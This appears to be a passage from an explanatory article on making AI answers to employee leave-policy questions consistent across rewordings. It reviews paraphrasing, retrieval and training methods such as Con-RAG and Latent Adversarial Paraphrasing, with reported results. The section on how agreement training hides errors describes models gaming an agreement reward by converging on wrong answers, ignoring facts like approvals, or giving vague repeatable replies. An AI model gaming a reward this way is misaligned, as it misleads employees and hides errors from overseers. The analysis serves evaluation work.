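| Llama-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
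| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues count as an improvement. But for five of those six, wrong answers rose far more than correct ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave about nine extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. These five models mostly became more willing to guess. Only GPT-4.1's result looks like better recall, and its gain is 2.4 points. More guessing is bad for leave questions, because a wrong answer usually does more harm than a refusal.

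The experiment also didn't test whether self-paraphrasing makes a system more consistent. That would require giving the system several wordings of each question and comparing its conclusions. Self-paraphrasing makes every answer longer and slower, and the model may add or lose a fact in paraphrases that nobody checks.

Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, instead used a search engine to find stored questions similar to the user's and added them to the prompt. This improved performance on factual questions by four to eight percentage points, but it needs a large store of questions and a second search. In a helpdesk log, though, the most similar question may come from someone with nine days left or with a manager's approval, and the model could mix up the two people's facts. Removing personal facts from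 the stored questions would reduce that risk.

### Training a model to agree with itself

If the conclusion still changes with the passages and facts fixed, the remaining option is to change the model. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* proposes a training method called Con-RAG. For each question, the model writes four answers to each of six paraphrases, using whatever passages each paraphrase retrieves. Every answer earns a reward for resembling the answers to the other paraphrases. With $n$ paraphrases and $g$ answers to each, the reward for answer $j$ to paraphrase $i$ is

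$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u \neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the answer and $\text{sim}$ measures how many words or word pairs two answers share. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. With six paraphrases and four answers to each, this takes 480 comparisons per question, so the researchers compared each answer with a random three others, or 72 in all.

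On TriviaQA, agreement across paraphrases rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and exactly correct answers rose from 56% to 77%. Training on TriviaQA also rewarded correct answers, so not all of the gain comes from rewarding agreement. Training on ELI5 and Natural Questions used no answer key, and a judge model scored accuracy. On ELI5, agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and accuracy rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. These changes in accuracy are too small to interpret, because the study gives no margins of error and its accuracies are mostly whole percentages, which suggests test sets of around 100 questions.

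Con-RAG does not make answers take longer. But the researchers trained every part of the model, using eight data-centre processors, and an employer can do such training only on a model whose parameters it can change.

Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, which Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, developed, doesn't need written paraphrases. It works on the list of numbers that represents a question inside the model. For Llama-2-13B, Fu and Barez found that the paraphrase with the worst answer tended to lie further from the original question than other paraphrases did. The link between this distance and the loss of quality was modest, with a correlation of 0.36. Their training method imitates such distant paraphrases by altering the numbers directly, in two alternating steps:

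1. Find the largest alteration $\delta$ that barely changes how well the model predicts the desired answer. If $J_0$ is the prediction error without the alteration and $J_\delta$ the error with it, the method maximises $\|\delta\|$ subject to $|J_\delta - J_0| \le \epsilon$.
2. Keep that alteration in place and train the model to give the desired answer anyway.

Fu and Barez tested this on 100 requests with ten human-checked paraphrases each. A judge model compared every answer with GPT-4's answer to the original request, and each request was scored by its worst result. The method raised this worst-case score by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary training on the same examples. It requires extra computation during training but none afterwards. The judge chose the better overall response, so some of the gain could come from style, and the test doesn't measure how often a conclusion changed.

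### How training for agreement can hide errors

Con-RAG's reward for agreement doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. In the invented results, the question about an employee who will have only eight months of service by 31 December got the correct "no" for two of its five wordings and "if approved" for the other three. If the reward were just the share of the other four answers with the same conclusion, each wrong answer would earn 0.5 for agreeing with two others, and each correct answer would earn 0.25 for agreeing with one. Training would push the system towards "if approved" under every wording. Agreement would rise from 40% to 100%, while accuracy would fall from 40% to zero.

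The Capital One study argues that agreement across wordings usually favours the correct answer, because a model that makes up an answer is unlikely to make up the same one each time. Its trivia results support this, as training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on TriviaQA for agreement alone raised its exactly correct answers from 42.0% to 51.5%. But a leave question has only a few possible answers, so wrong answers are much more likely to match.

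The reward can also teach a model to ignore facts. If the training set contains an invalid paraphrase that begins "Now that my line manager has approved it in writing", the model gets the highest reward by ignoring those words. Over many such paraphrases, it could learn to overlook approvals in general. A model can also earn the reward with vague answers such as "It depends on your circumstances, so please check with HR", which is easy to repeat for every wording of every question. When training without an answer key, the researchers therefore penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and recommend watching for answers that grow more alike in wording while judged accuracy falls.

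Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing has a similar weakness, because it treats an alteration as harmless if the desired answer stays about as predictable as before. If length of service already has little effect on a model's answer, an alteration that erases "eight months" would count as harmless, and the training could reduce that effect further.

The study acknowledges that Con-RAG can produce answers that are consistent but wrong, and suggests that this is still better than being both inconsistent and wrong. That is doubtful for a policy system. A paraphrase test can detect conflicting answers, and two colleagues who compare notes may notice them. If every employee with eight months of service gets the same wrong answer, nobody has a reason to question it.

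Contrast questions, in which a changed fact should change the answer, reveal the damage from this training. In the invented example, the trained system answers "if approved" for employees with two years of service and for those with eight months, so it fails the contrast pair even though both paraphrase sets score 100%. The study checked accuracy and tried its models on a second set of questions, but it reports no contrast test. An employer who trains a system this way should run the same contrast questions before and after. Some contrast questions can also be used in training, with a reward for the correct conclusion, as long as those in the test depend on different facts. Otherwise, the test may miss that the model has learned to react to eight months of service but still ignores a manager's approval.
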